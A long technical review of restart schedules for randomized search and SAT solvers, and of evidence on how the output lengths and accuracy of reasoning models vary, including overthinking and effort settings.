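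A schedule developed for the puzzle game Sokoban, in which a neural network proposed moves and each run was a random sequence of moves, uses the simpler sequence 1, 2, 1, 4, 1, 2, 1, 8, and so on. Each length is the largest power of two that divides the run's number. The average total running time is at most c + W(log₂ W + 6.1). In the two-speed example with a unit of 1,000, this bound is about 15,000 tokens, compared with 2.3 million for the 1993 bound. The actual average is 2,480 tokens, slightly worse than the Luby sequence's 2,170. Such bounds show how running time grows, but they are poor estimates of its actual value.

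### When restarting is slower than not restarting

The Luby sequence does badly when every attempt takes exactly 10,000 tokens, because every restart is then wasted. With a unit of 100 tokens, it uses 89,600 tokens on runs that are too short before it begins one that is long enough, so it takes ten times as long as letting the first attempt finish. Whenever running times vary little, the logarithmic factor adds running time with no benefit.

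Ashur and Har-Peled show that making each run longer than the last by a constant factor can be arbitrarily bad. Their example is an algorithm that finishes after one second with probability 1/100 and otherwise runs forever. It takes 100 seconds on average with a cutoff of one second, and about 315 with the Luby sequence. If each run is twice as long as the last, there is an 82 percent chance that the first 20 runs all fail, which takes 12 days. The average time is infinite, because each further run is twice as long but only 1 percent less likely to be needed.

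Slower growth avoids this. Scaman proved that if a share q of attempts finish within time t, a growth factor of 1/(1 − q/2) keeps the average running time below 4t/q. For q = 1/2, each run is a third longer than the last, and the average is at most eight times the median running time. In the two-speed example, this schedule takes about 7,000 tokens and the Luby sequence takes 19,600 when both start with a run of one token. But the growth factor has to suit the share of attempts that succeed. Growth by a third still gives an infinite average for the algorithm that succeeds once in 100 tries.

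Since q is usually unknown, Scaman's method interleaves the schedules for q = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and gives each a fixed share of the computation. The total is then at most the cost of the best of these schedules divided by its share. Up to a constant, the average cost is

(t/q) × [1 + log(1/q) × (log log(1/q))²]

for the best choice of t and q. The penalty depends on how rarely attempts succeed and no longer on how long they take, so it stays constant when most attempts succeed eventually. This doesn't contradict the 1993 lower bound, which concerns the worst F among all those with the same best cost. Scaman's full method also includes the Luby sequence in the mixture, so it is never worse than that sequence by more than a constant factor.

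For a running time of exactly c, Scaman's guarantee is 23c. The Luby sequence also takes no more than 23c when c is at most 2,048 units, so Scaman's guarantee is better only for longer runs or a very small unit.

Scaman's work extends *The Wrong Direction of Jensen's Inequality Is Algorithmically Right*, in which Or Zamir found a schedule whose average running time is within a constant factor of the geometric mean of a single attempt's running time. The geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary mean, and in the two-speed example it is 10,000 tokens instead of 50,500. However, the geometric mean is infinite if an attempt might never succeed. Scaman's bound stays finite in that case, which is usual for reasoning models because an attempt can end on a wrong answer.

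A search on many processors can draw each run length at random. Ashur and Har-Peled propose choosing length t with probability proportional to 1/t², which with high probability keeps the expected running time within a logarithmic factor of the best. The processors don't need to coordinate, since each draws its own lengths. Running many copies without restarts is less reliable. Amato and colleagues point out that with the same one-in-100 algorithm, there is a 52 percent chance that all 64 parallel copies fail. They also tested schedules that pause runs and resume them later, but on their hardware the overhead of the paused processes outweighed the work saved.

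### Restarts in SAT solvers

SAT solvers have used restarts more than almost any other kind of program. A SAT solver decides whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. When the current choices lead to a contradiction, called a conflict, most modern solvers derive a new condition, called a learned clause, that rules out the combination responsible. Solvers usually measure the length of a run by the number of conflicts.

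In *Evaluating CDCL Restart Schemes*, Biere and Fröhlich (2015) compared restart schedules in the solver Lingeling on 300 formulas from the 2014 SAT competition, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per formula. The table shows how many formulas each version solved.

| Schedule | Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 8 conflicts | 49 | 90 | 139 |
| Fixed, 16 conflicts | 56 | 88 | 144 |
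| Fixed, 256 conflicts | 83 | 85 | 168 |
| Luby, unit of 1 conflict | 72 | 84 | 156 |
| Luby, unit of 2 conflicts | 80 | 88 | 168 |
| Inner/outer, unit of 1 conflict | 80 | 81 | 161 |
| Adaptive, best version | 86 | 95 | 181 |

The inner/outer schedule makes each run 10 percent longer than the last until it reaches a limit, then returns to short runs and raises the limit. An early version of the solver MiniSat used plain geometric growth, by a factor of 1.5, which soon led to very long runs and few restarts.

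The best Luby schedule and the best fixed cutoff solved equally many formulas. The Luby runs averaged 17 conflicts, yet a fixed cutoff of 16 solved 24 fewer formulas, so much of the Luby schedule's success came from its occasional long runs. The best cutoff also varied with the type of problem. On formulas derived from the cryptographic hash function SHA, Lingeling solved 13 with a cutoff of 256 conflicts and none with cutoffs of 16 or fewer. On one class of hardware-checking problems, it did best with a cutoff of 8.

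The adaptive schedule comes from the solver Glucose, which scores each learned clause by how many separate levels of choices it involves (lower is better). The solver restarts when the average score of recent clauses is clearly worse than the long-run average, but delays the restart if it has assigned unusually many variables, since it may be close to a solution. Biere and Fröhlich's version solved 181 of 300 formulas, compared with 180 for the best fixed cutoff chosen in hindsight for each class of problems. They picked this version as the best of several tested on the same formulas, which slightly inflates its result, but most of the other adaptive versions also beat every fixed and Luby schedule.

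The theory of independent runs fits these solvers poorly because they use state-preserving restarts. At each restart, a modern solver discards its current assignment but keeps the learned clauses, its ranking of the variables and the last value it gave each variable. It may restart hundreds of times per second. Zhang, Chen and Cai (2024), in *Revisiting Restarts of CDCL*, found that these restarts leave much of the variation in running time. They ran a leading solver, Kissat-MAB, on each formula from 100 random initial orderings of the variables. On satisfiable formulas, a quarter of the runs were at least twice as fast as the standard version and another quarter at least twice as slow. For a third of these formulas, at least one ordering made the solver at least 32 times as fast. Running times on unsatisfiable formulas varied much less. Zhang and colleagues attribute the variation to the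 kept ranking and values, which tend to lead the solver back to the region it has just left.

They then made three solvers discard one kind of information at intervals, and tested them on formulas from two competitions. Discarding the ranking of the variables let the solvers solve four to nine more formulas out of 400 in all six comparisons. Discarding the learned clauses lowered the total in all six, because the solvers solved 6 to 12 fewer unsatisfiable formulas and usually only a few more satisfiable ones. A plausible reason is that a learned clause follows logically from the formula, so it stays true however badly the search was going, while the ranking and the values are only guesses. The code edits that a restarted agent inherits are more like these guesses than like learned clauses.

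A solver can also learn during its run how often to reset, which erases more than an ordinary restart does. In *A Reinforcement Learning based Reset Policy for CDCL SAT Solvers* (2024), the solver repeatedly chooses whether to reset and estimates the value of each option by trying it. Four solvers performed better with this policy than without it, both on competition formulas and on a set of 500 Satcoin problems.

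### Learning from failed runs and from other problems

When F is unknown, a failed run is evidence about it. Suppose a problem is equally likely to be one of two types. On the first type, each attempt has a 1/2 chance of succeeding at 1,000 tokens and otherwise never succeeds. On the second, every attempt succeeds at exactly 10,000 tokens. The best fixed cutoff is 10,000 tokens, which uses 10,500 tokens on average. Making two runs of 1,000 tokens and then one of 10,000, and returning to short runs if that fails too, lowers the average to about 7,560. The long run is justified after two short failures because they raise the probability of the second type from 1/2 to 4/5.

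Ruan, Horvitz and Kautz studied this kind of dependence between runs. They computed the best policy in advance by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the possible later states of the search, and combined it with observations of the running solver. Their *Hardness-Aware Restart Policies* had the solver update its estimate of how hard the current problem is. *Dynamic Restart Policies*, by Kautz, Horvitz and colleagues, based the decision to restart on features of the problem and of the solver's activity. Such policies fall between the two classical cases, in which the searcher knows F completely or not at all. Jain and Vedam cite them as direct forerunners of the monitors that decide whether to restart a coding agent.

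A searcher can also learn a restart schedule from earlier problems. In *Restart Schedules for Ensembles of Problem Instances*, Streeter, Golovin and Smith (2007) looked for a single schedule to use on a whole set of problems. They gave algorithms for computing a nearly optimal schedule when the distribution for each problem is known, and bounds on how well a schedule learned from training problems carries over to new ones. They also covered schedules that adapt as problems arrive one at a time. *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts* (2017) derives conditions for the best cutoff when running times are known to follow a lognormal, Pareto or Weibull distribution. The searcher still has to estimate the distribution's parameters to find the cutoff. Lorenz and Nickerl note that in practice programmers usually prefer the Luby sequence, which doesn't require knowing the distribution.

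If the quality of partial results can be measured, a searcher can start several runs, pause them and continue only the most promising. Weise, Wu and Wagner (2018), in *An Improved Generic BET-AND-RUN Strategy for Speeding Up Stochastic Local Search*, studied this on two problems, finding short round trips through a set of cities and small sets of points that touch every link in a network. They cite earlier work in which the best version gave each of 40 runs 1 percent of the total time, then gave the leader the remaining 60 percent. Luby run lengths did worse in that earlier work.

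The run that leads early does not always win. With 40 runs and a budget of 100 seconds, 40 of them spent on the opening runs, another run would have overtaken the leader 12 percent of the time on the round trips and 23 percent on the networks. Weise and colleagues tried to predict the winner by fitting curves and small neural networks to each run's progress. Some predictors did better than choosing the current leader, but that simple rule remained a very reliable baseline.

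## Do reasoning models have heavy-tailed running times?

Restarting helps most when attempts at the same problem vary widely in length and an attempt that has run for a long time is likely to run for much longer. Chat models' output lengths often follow this pattern. The evidence for reasoning models is mixed. Among attempts that finish, the longest of twenty is typically only two or three times as long as the shortest, but some models also have many attempts that never finish.

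### Output lengths of chat models

*Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* sampled 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The answers came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that does not write a long chain of thought. On average, the standard deviation of the length was 1.09 times the mean, compared with 1 for an exponential distribution, and the ratio was above 1 for 78.6 percent of prompts. The 99th percentile was on average 10.8 times the median, compared with 6.6 times for an exponential distribution. The longest tenth of the outputs contained 35.7 percent of the total length, only slightly more than the 33 percent for an exponential distribution.

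The spread depended on the kind of prompt. For conversation and role-play, the 99th percentile was 16.5 times the median. For code and other structured output, it was 6.9 times the median and the standard deviation was 0.87 times the mean, so the spread was close to that of an exponential distribution. Of the study's categories, code is the closest to what people ask of reasoning models.

The researchers also fitted several distributions to each prompt's 100 lengths and tested the fit. The exponential passed for 10.7 percent of prompts, the lognormal for 60.3 percent and the log-t for 93.1 percent. A length has a log-t distribution if its logarithm follows Student's t, a bell curve with heavy tails. These pass rates are inflated because the researchers tested each fit on the same lengths they had used to make it. But the log-t still passed for 90.6 percent of prompts when they fixed one of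 its parameters to give it as many free parameters as the lognormal. The log-t's tail is so heavy that its mean is infinite unless a token limit cuts it off. A sample of 100 outputs is too small to show whether the real tail is that heavy, since it contains almost no information about lengths that occur once in 10,000 attempts.

*Robust Length Prediction* found a narrower spread with Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, two small models without long reasoning. Across mathematics, coding, long documents and chat, output lengths typically differed from the median for their prompt by 11.5 to 18.2 percent. For six example prompts, each sampled 100 times, the longest output was 2.0 to 4.0 times the median. These examples look lighter-tailed than an exponential distribution, for which the longest of 100 draws is typically about seven times the median, although the paper calls them consistent with a heavy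 tail. The models' fixed system prompt may partly explain the narrower spread, since in a separate test on 500 coding problems it usually shortened the outputs and often made their lengths less variable.

### How varying stopping rates make a heavy tail

The scheduling study includes a theorem about where a heavy tail could come from. Suppose that each attempt has its own chance p of stopping at each token, and that p stays the same throughout the attempt. The attempt then runs past n tokens with probability (1 − p)^n, which decays exponentially. If p varies between attempts with density f, the output length L satisfies

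P(L > n) = ∫ (1 − p)^n f(p) dp, for p from 0 to 1.

The theorem states that if f(p) behaves like c × p^(α−1) for p near zero, with positive constants c and α, then for large n

P(L > n) ≈ c × Γ(α) / n^α.

This is a power law with exponent α, where Γ is the gamma function and Γ(α) is a constant. It arises because an attempt is likely to pass n tokens only if its stopping rate is below roughly 1/n, and the share of attempts with such low rates is proportional to 1/n^α. For example, if all rates between 0 and 1 are equally likely, α is 1 and the probability of passing n tokens is exactly 1/(n + 1).

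The hazard falls because attempts with high stopping rates finish early, so those still running are mostly ones with low rates, even though no single attempt becomes less likely to stop as it goes on. Suppose half of all attempts stop with probability 1/100 at each token and the other half with probability 1/10,000. A new attempt runs for 5,050 tokens on average. Almost every attempt still running after 1,000 tokens is a slow one and needs another 10,000 on average. If stopping always meant success, restarting any attempt still running at 200 tokens would reduce the average total from 5,050 tokens to about 320. The mixture's tail eventually decays exponentially at the slower rate, so restarts can help a great deal even without a power-law tail.

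The theorem depends on its assumption about f, which the study does not test by measuring stopping rates. Real stopping rates also change within an attempt, since a model almost never stops in the middle of a sentence but often stops after a conclusion. The study gives the example of JSON, a data format in which a model is unlikely to stop between an opening bracket and the closing one. But that only delays the end until the bracket closes, so an attempt caught in a loop is a better example of a stopping rate that stays near zero. The theorem also doesn't explain the log-t fit, because a log-t tail eventually falls more slowly than any power law.

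### The first token

*Beyond the Opening* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that an early random choice can affect the length of a whole attempt. The researchers studied three small reasoning models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. On grade-school mathematics problems, more than 90 percent of the chains of thought began with one of four words: "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First". Chains that began with "Okay" or "Alright" were much longer on average. This difference remained when the researchers chose the first word themselves, so the word was not merely a sign of a harder problem.

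They then took chains that began with "Okay" or "Alright", replaced that first token, kept the next 199 tokens and let the model continue. For the smallest model, changing the first token to "To" reduced the average remaining length from 1,461 tokens to 419, while accuracy fell only from 88.6 to 86.3 percent. The effect was much weaker on programming problems, where the same kind of replacement shortened the rest of the chain by 5 to 13 percent.

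The first token had this effect through a small number of later positions. The 10 percent of positions where predictions depended most on the first token accounted for 69 to 82 percent of the total difference in predictions. When Liu and colleagues blocked the model from attending to the first token at the most sensitive positions, the gap in length between outputs beginning with "First" and those beginning with "Okay" shrank by 51 to 96 percent.

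A cold restart draws the first token again, so it can turn a long attempt into a short one, but a shorter attempt is not always better. When the researchers changed the first token from "To" or "First" to "Okay" on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the rest of the chain became several times longer and accuracy rose by 8 to 13 percentage points. All three models learned from DeepSeek-R1, and other reasoning models may not respond to their opening words this way.

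### Output length is not completion time

In restart theory, some cutoff is guaranteed to help when the standard deviation of completion times is larger than the mean. This guarantee doesn't extend to these output lengths, because an attempt can stop with a wrong answer.

In the earlier two-speed example, attempts succeed at 1,000 or 100,000 tokens with equal probability (50,500 on average), and a cutoff at 1,000 greatly reduces the average number of tokens needed. Now suppose the short attempts all end in wrong answers and the long ones in right answers. The output lengths are the same, but a search with that cutoff never finds a right answer.

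The test for a useful cutoff can take wrong answers into account. Let q be the probability that an attempt ends with a correct answer if nobody interrupts it. With a verifier and cold restarts, a correct answer then costs E[L]/q tokens on average. For an attempt still running at c tokens, let r(c) be the expected number of tokens remaining and s(c) the probability that it ends correctly. Stopping at c lowers the average cost exactly when

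r(c) / s(c) > E[L] / q.

The left side is the number of further tokens per correct answer from continuing, and the right side is the number of tokens per correct answer from starting again. If every attempt succeeds, this reduces to the earlier test, which compares the expected remaining time with the expected time of a new attempt. In the example with short wrong answers, an attempt that passes 1,000 tokens needs 99,000 more and always succeeds, while starting again takes 50,500/0.5 = 101,000 tokens per correct answer, so the attempt should continue.

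The length of a correct attempt can overstate how long the model took to find the answer, since it may go on checking long afterward. The number of tokens used so far is also not enough to decide whether to restart, since Jain and Vedam prove that no cutoff shorter than the budget helps for every distribution of completion times.

### Repeated attempts by reasoning models

The most useful data include both the length and correctness of many attempts at the same problem. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, sampled 20 answers per question from four open reasoning models. For each question, they compared the shortest reasoning chain, the longest and a random one. The table gives averages over three sets of competition mathematics problems.

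| Model | Shortest of 20 | Random | Longest of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 7,083 tokens, 63.4% correct | 12,270 tokens, 47.7% | 19,098 tokens, 28.9% |
| R1-32B | 5,791 tokens, 60.0% | 11,218 tokens, 55.5% | 19,233 tokens, 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 10,109 tokens, 71.1% | 14,685 tokens, 68.9% | 21,867 tokens, 56.7% |
| R1-670B | 12,750 tokens, 83.3% | 18,954 tokens, 78.2% | 24,615 tokens, 58.9% |

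These lengths vary far less than they would if they were exponentially distributed. The longest of 20 draws from an exponential distribution averages 3.6 times the mean, and the shortest averages one twentieth of it. Here the longest chain was 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as a random one, and the shortest was 52 to 69 percent as long. The figures for the longest chains are too low, because Hassid and colleagues left out attempts that had not finished thinking within 32,768 tokens. But the limit hardly affects the shortest chains, which matter more for restarts because the large gains in the classical examples come from attempts that succeed very quickly. Such attempts seem to be rare on these problems.

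Long attempts were also less accurate than short ones at the same question, by up to 34.5 percentage points. But a long attempt may be close to an answer, so lower accuracy alone doesn't justify abandoning it. We can roughly compare continuing with restarting by treating the averages in the table as if they described a single question. For R1-670B, a new attempt uses 18,954 tokens on average and is right 78.2 percent of the time, so restarting takes about 24,200 tokens per correct answer. Suppose the current attempt has already used 18,954 tokens and will turn out to be the longest of 20. It needs about 5,700 more and has a 58.9 percent chance of being right, so continuing takes far fewer tokens, 9,600 per correct answer. For R1-32B, the two options are nearly tied, at about 21,200 tokens for continuing and 20,200 for restarting. The calculation is biased towards restarting because most attempts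 that pass the average length finish sooner than the longest of 20. It is also biased towards continuing because it leaves out attempts that never finish.

Several other studies find that failed attempts run longer. *LongReasonArena* (2025) describes failed chains that move from one wrong result to another and return to results the model had already rejected. In their work on Re², Wang and colleagues found that models trained with conventional reinforcement learning wrote longer chains when they were wrong, often because they were trying to repair a bad beginning. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) reports that in repeated samples of the same problems, longer chains brought no matching improvement beyond a certain length. These findings suggest that the chance of success falls late in an attempt. They don't show whether it falls far enough to make a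 restart worthwhile, which also depends on how many tokens the attempt still needs.

### Attempts that never finish

A token limit cuts off the longest runs, which matter most in judging whether a distribution has a heavy tail. In *SEER*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave open models programming problems with a limit of 16,384 tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 reached the limit on 52.7 percent of the 1,055 problems in LiveCodeBench. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B reached it on 19.0 percent, and gpt-oss-20b on 8.8 percent.

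Because 52.7 percent of the small model's outputs reached the 16,384-token limit, their median length is unknown, and the reported average of 10,500 tokens is only a lower bound on the true average. If that average counts each cut-off output as 16,384 tokens, the outputs that finished averaged about 3,900. With a constant hazard and the same share cut off, they would have averaged about 7,300. So outputs tended to finish either early or not at all within the limit, as they would with a falling hazard. However, the sample contains one attempt at each of many problems, so the pattern could also come from a mixture of easy and hard problems.

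Huang and colleagues classed 2,848 of the 3,298 cut-off outputs across the experiments (86.4 percent) as loops, using the same repetition rule as Pipis and colleagues. A higher token limit would probably not have helped these attempts. Some cutoff is essential because attempts can loop forever, and the token limit already serves as one. Whether a lower limit would be better depends on how many correct answers arrive late.

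### Spread within problems and between problems

A restart makes a new attempt at the same problem, so it can only exploit differences between those attempts, not the fact that some problems need more tokens than others.

Suppose there are two sets of ten problems. In the first set, every problem is like the original two-speed example. In the second, every attempt at five of the problems succeeds at 1,000 tokens, and every attempt at the other five succeeds at 100,000. With one attempt per problem, both sets give about the same mixture of lengths. But a cutoff at 1,000 tokens makes the search much faster in the first set, while making five of the problems in the second impossible to solve.

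The total variance of completion times across a set of problems has two parts:

Var(T) = average variance within a problem + variance of the problems' average times.

The first case has only the first part, and the second case has only the second. A second attempt at each problem is enough to tell them apart. The two completion times differ for about half of the problems in the first case and for none in the second. (Differences between problems matter for other purposes. Averaging over problems with different success rates can, by the same mathematics as the stopping-rate theorem, produce a power law in pass@k.)

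Many published results mix the two kinds of spread. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) sampled three attempts at each of 150 MATH-500 problems and sorted each model's 450 attempts by length. DeepSeek-R1 was right in 93.3 percent of attempts in the third and fourth tenths but only 44.4 percent in the longest tenth. Qwen3-30B-Thinking's accuracy fell from 100 percent in the second tenth to 68.9 percent in the ninth, then rose to 84.4 percent in the longest, though the paper calls it essentially flat. Each tenth contains only 45 attempts, so some of this variation is noise.

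Hard problems tend to have both longer chains and more wrong answers, so the drop for DeepSeek-R1 doesn't show that a long attempt at a given problem is worse than a short one. In *LongReasonArena*, even correct chains generally grew longer as problems required more steps. Hassid and colleagues avoid this confusion by ranking chains only against others for the same question. They found that the shorter chains for a given question are more often right, even though harder questions need longer reasoning.

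*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) comes closer to measuring completion times. Its researchers gave small models four new attempts at each of several token budgets and recorded how many problems they solved. Of the problems it didn't solve almost at once, Ministral-3 solved none with 1,024 tokens, then 19, 45 and finally 79 percent as the budget grew to 8,192. Gemma-4 stayed between 10 and 12 percent at every budget.

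Although it looks like F, Ministral-3's curve gives the share of problems solved, not the chance that an attempt at a particular problem succeeds. If the 45 percent solved at 4,096 tokens (the budgets appear to double at each step) were the chance of success on every problem, c/F(c) would estimate about 9,100 tokens per success, compared with 10,400 at 8,192, and the shorter cutoff would look better. But the model may reliably solve 45 percent of the problems within 4,096 tokens and need more tokens for the rest, in which case restarting at 4,096 would never solve the rest.

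## When does more thinking make answers worse?

In classical restart theory, the search stops when a verifier detects the first right answer. Without a verifier, a model can reach a right answer, keep thinking and finish with a wrong one. This is harmful overthinking, as distinct from verbose overthinking, which only wastes tokens. Researchers have found that models waste many tokens this way. Models also lose right answers, but the usual measurements exaggerate the harm, and current frontier models rarely score clearly worse when they think for longer.

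### Cutting a chain at many points

The most detailed measurements come from Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*. They gave six open models 963 questions in competition mathematics (AIME and MATH-500), graduate-level science (GPQA) and programming (LiveCodeBench). Each model wrote 16 chains of thought per question. The researchers divided every chain into steps of about 256 tokens, cut it after each step, and had the model answer 16 times from the part they kept. Plotting the share of correct answers at each cut gives an accuracy curve for that chain, from no thinking to the full chain.

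Let L(k) be the number of thinking tokens kept at cut k, P(k) the accuracy there, n the last cut, and k* the earliest cut with the highest accuracy. Two numbers then summarize the curve:

overthinking ratio = 1 − L(k*)/L(n)

accuracy loss = P(k*) − P(n)

Between 41 and 74 percent of a model's thinking came after its accuracy peaked, depending on the model, and final accuracy was 5.6 to 13.4 percentage points below the peak. The table gives averages over the six models.

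| Questions | Accuracy without thinking | Accuracy with full chain | Thinking after the peak | Loss from the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 13% | 67% | 57% | 4.9 points |
| MATH-500 | 69% | 95% | 79% | 1.8 points |
| GPQA | 37% | 63% | 61% | 17.0 points |
| LiveCodeBench | 26% | 62% | 60% | 12.4 points |

MATH-500 has the most thinking after the accuracy peak but the smallest loss in accuracy, so more wasted thinking does not mean more harm. Most steps late in a chain leave accuracy unchanged, but among those that change it, a growing share lower it.

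Guan and colleagues probably overestimate the share of wasted thinking for some models, because they let each answer run to 4,096 tokens and did not count those tokens as thinking. *OS-Pruner* (Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues, 2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, one of the six tested here, continues reasoning in its answer when its chain of thought is cut very early. By contrast, gpt-oss-20b answered when told to, and it has the lowest overthinking ratio of the six.

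Caldarella and colleagues cut the model's reasoning at different points, forced one answer at each cut, and looked for the first right one. On AIME 2025, the small model Qwen3 finished with the right answer on 58.3 percent of questions, but gave it at some cut on 91.7 percent. They call the difference, 33 percent of questions, the rate of harmful overthinking. It was 22 percent on GPQA and averaged about 10 percent for a group of models that reason about images. They also took 4,842 chains that reached a right answer but ended with a wrong one, and had another model compare the last right point in each with its end. Most of the errors were misreadings of the image or faulty logic, and calculation errors were never the most common kind. In one chain, a model correctly counted six bricks, then misread part of the picture and changed its answer to five.

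### Why hindsight exaggerates the loss

Both methods choose the best stopping point after checking the answers against the key. Some cuts look best only by luck. Suppose a chain's true accuracy is 50 percent at each of 30 cuts. With 16 answers per cut, the luckiest cut will have about 12 right answers on average, or 75 percent. The measured loss then averages 25 points, although the model has lost nothing. (Luck matters less when accuracy is close to 0 or 100 percent.)

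Guan and colleagues tested for this by recalculating the loss with fewer answers per cut. The loss was 11.07 points with 4 answers, 9.87 with 8, 9.34 with 12 and 9.03 with all 16. Plotted against one over the square root of the number of answers, these figures lie almost exactly on a straight line. Extending the line to an unlimited number of answers gives a loss of about 7 points, so luck may account for roughly 2 of the 9 points.

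Another source of exaggeration remains even if we collect more answers. Suppose a model would be right half the time if it answered at the start of any chain. By the end, half the chains have settled on the right answer and half on a wrong one. Accuracy is 50 percent at both points, so thinking has done no harm on average. But every chain that ends wrong shows a fall from 50 percent to zero, while the others show no loss, so the average measured loss is 25 points.

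It is fairer to compare full chains with a stopping point shared by all attempts at a question, because a shared point can't be tailored to one chain. When Guan and colleagues chose the best stopping point separately for each chain, accuracy was about 81 percent, compared with 72.3 percent for full chains. With one token limit per question, applied to all 16 chains, the best possible accuracy was about 76 percent. That is less than half the gain, and choosing these limits still requires the answer key.

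Without the answer key, stopping early can lower accuracy. Caldarella and colleagues ended each chain once the forced answer had stayed the same for two steps. This shortened the image models' chains from 17 steps to 5 but lowered accuracy from 66.5 to 63.2 percent.

### Length, difficulty and error

Much of the older evidence for overthinking is only that wrong answers are longer. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025), wrong responses to problems from the MATH collection averaged more than 6,000 tokens, and right ones fewer than 3,000. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found the same trend among responses that ended well before the token limit, so the trend isn't caused only by models running out of tokens.

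Hard problems lead to both long chains and wrong answers. Suppose a model writes about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and gets 95 percent right, and about 10,000 on hard problems and gets 40 percent right. Even if every extra thousand tokens raised accuracy by two points on both kinds of problem, the long responses in the combined data would still be far less accurate than the short ones. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* does not settle whether the models are responding sensibly to difficulty or the extra length is causing errors.

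Hassid and colleagues compared attempts at the same problem, which removes the effect of difficulty, and still found that shorter attempts were more often right. *ShorterBetter* (2025) sampled 10 responses to each of 150 problems from two small models and kept the problems with both right and wrong responses. The wrong responses were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for one model and 5,910 for the other.

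*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compared the length of each attempt with the lengths of correct attempts at the same question. On questions a model solved only some of the time, accuracy peaked at or slightly below the average length of a correct attempt, and was lower for much shorter or much longer attempts. Length made little difference on questions the model nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong.

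Even these comparisons don't show that length causes errors, because a mistake can also make the reasoning longer. A model that goes wrong early may run into contradictions and spend thousands of tokens trying to resolve them. Cutting that attempt short would only produce the wrong answer sooner. To isolate the effect of length, researchers have to set the length themselves.

### The inverted U

In *When More is Less*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to add up lists of numbers. A control token set how many additions the model performed in each step, so the same sum could take many small steps or a few large ones. Accuracy first rose with the number of steps and then fell. For sums with 24 additions, one model was right 96 percent of the time with 5 steps, 89 percent with 12 and 68 percent with 24. When the researchers then trained this model by reinforcement learning,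 it shifted toward the 5-step solutions.

Their explanation is that larger steps are harder, but more steps give more chances to make a mistake. Let N be the number of steps, σ the chance of setting up a step wrongly, and E the chance of calculating it wrongly. If any mistake ruins the answer, accuracy is proportional to

[(1 − σ)(1 − E)]^N.

In the simplest version, E = T/(NM), where T is the number of operations in the whole problem and M measures the model's ability. With T = 24, M = 48, σ = 0.005 and a constant of proportionality of 1, accuracy is 50 percent with one step, 58 percent with 5, 55 percent with 20 and 47 percent with 50. When the error rates are small, the best number of steps is about T/(M√(2σ)). If σ stays the same, harder problems therefore need longer chains and more capable models need shorter ones.

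Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen2.5 models, which do not write long chains of thought. They sampled 60 solutions of varied length to each question. The best length fell from 14 steps for the smallest model to 4 for the largest, and was longer for questions that were harder for the model. For the largest model, solutions of the best length were up to 40 percentage points more accurate than the longest ones. That gap is probably an overestimate, because they chose the best length after seeing which solutions were right, and had only a few solutions at each length.

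*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) proposes another explanation for tasks in which a model must track an exact state, such as the order of shuffled objects. As the chain grows, the model's attention to earlier states weakens, which makes each step more error-prone. GPT-4o, an older model, solved 78 percent of puzzles that needed at least 10 moves but 34 percent of those that needed 30. This comparison varies the puzzle instead of the amount of thinking, so it doesn't show that a longer chain hurts on a given puzzle. More tellingly, training a model on solutions of the best length improved accuracy by only 0.9 points. On such tasks, choosing the right length may matter less than letting the model run a program.

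### Giving up too early

On the rising side of the inverted U, models underthink. In the measurements by Guan and colleagues, the six models solved only 13 percent of AIME problems without thinking, so stopping too early can reduce accuracy far more than stopping too late. A model can also underthink while writing a long chain, as Yue Wang, Qiuzhi Liu and colleagues described in 2025. According to the survey by Hu and colleagues, they found that models propose many possible solutions without exploring the promising ones far enough. The survey also reports that models write very long chains for simple problems and reason too little about hard ones.

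In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) counted phrases that announce a change of approach, such as "let me try another way". These were 4.1 to 4.3 times as common in wrong chains as in right ones, and predicted failure better than any other sign they tried. But they counted per chain, and wrong chains are longer, so they have more room for such phrases. A change of approach can also be justified, as half of the apparent premature switches in the *ARBOR* study were. The counts therefore can't show how many right answers models lose by switching approach too early.

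Lee and colleagues also tried to train a model to reconsider more usefully. They split each chain at the points where the model stated an answer, then rewarded the parts that led to a right answer and penalized those that led to a wrong one. The model averaged 59.5 percent accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems, compared with 58.1 percent after the same reinforcement learning without this change.

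A simpler reward for short correct answers did worse, lowering accuracy on AIME 2024 to 58.5 percent from 60.5 percent before any of this training. The model trained with the more selective method found and resolved about twice as many contradictions in its correct chains as a conventionally trained model did. Pressure to be brief can discourage this useful checking as well as useless checking.

### Effort settings on current models

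Many current models have an effort setting that controls how much they think. Comparing settings avoids the hindsight problem, because the user chooses one before seeing any answers. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) compared settings on mazes, *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) on choosing the meaning of a word in context, and *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) on questions that require inspecting an image carefully. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, tested agents on tasks that included work in a computer terminal.

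| Task | Model | Lower effort | Higher effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes solved | GPT-5.5 | 15 (none) | 92 (low) |
| Mazes solved | GPT-5.5 | 92 (low) | 96 (medium) |
| Word meanings | GPT-5 Nano | 77.0% | 84.3% |
| Word meanings | GPT-5.5 | 95.0% (low) | 95.6% (xhigh) |
| Word meanings | Grok 4.3 | 93.1% (low) | 92.9% (high) |
| Image inspection | GPT-5.5 | 2.4% (none) | 10.6% (xhigh) |
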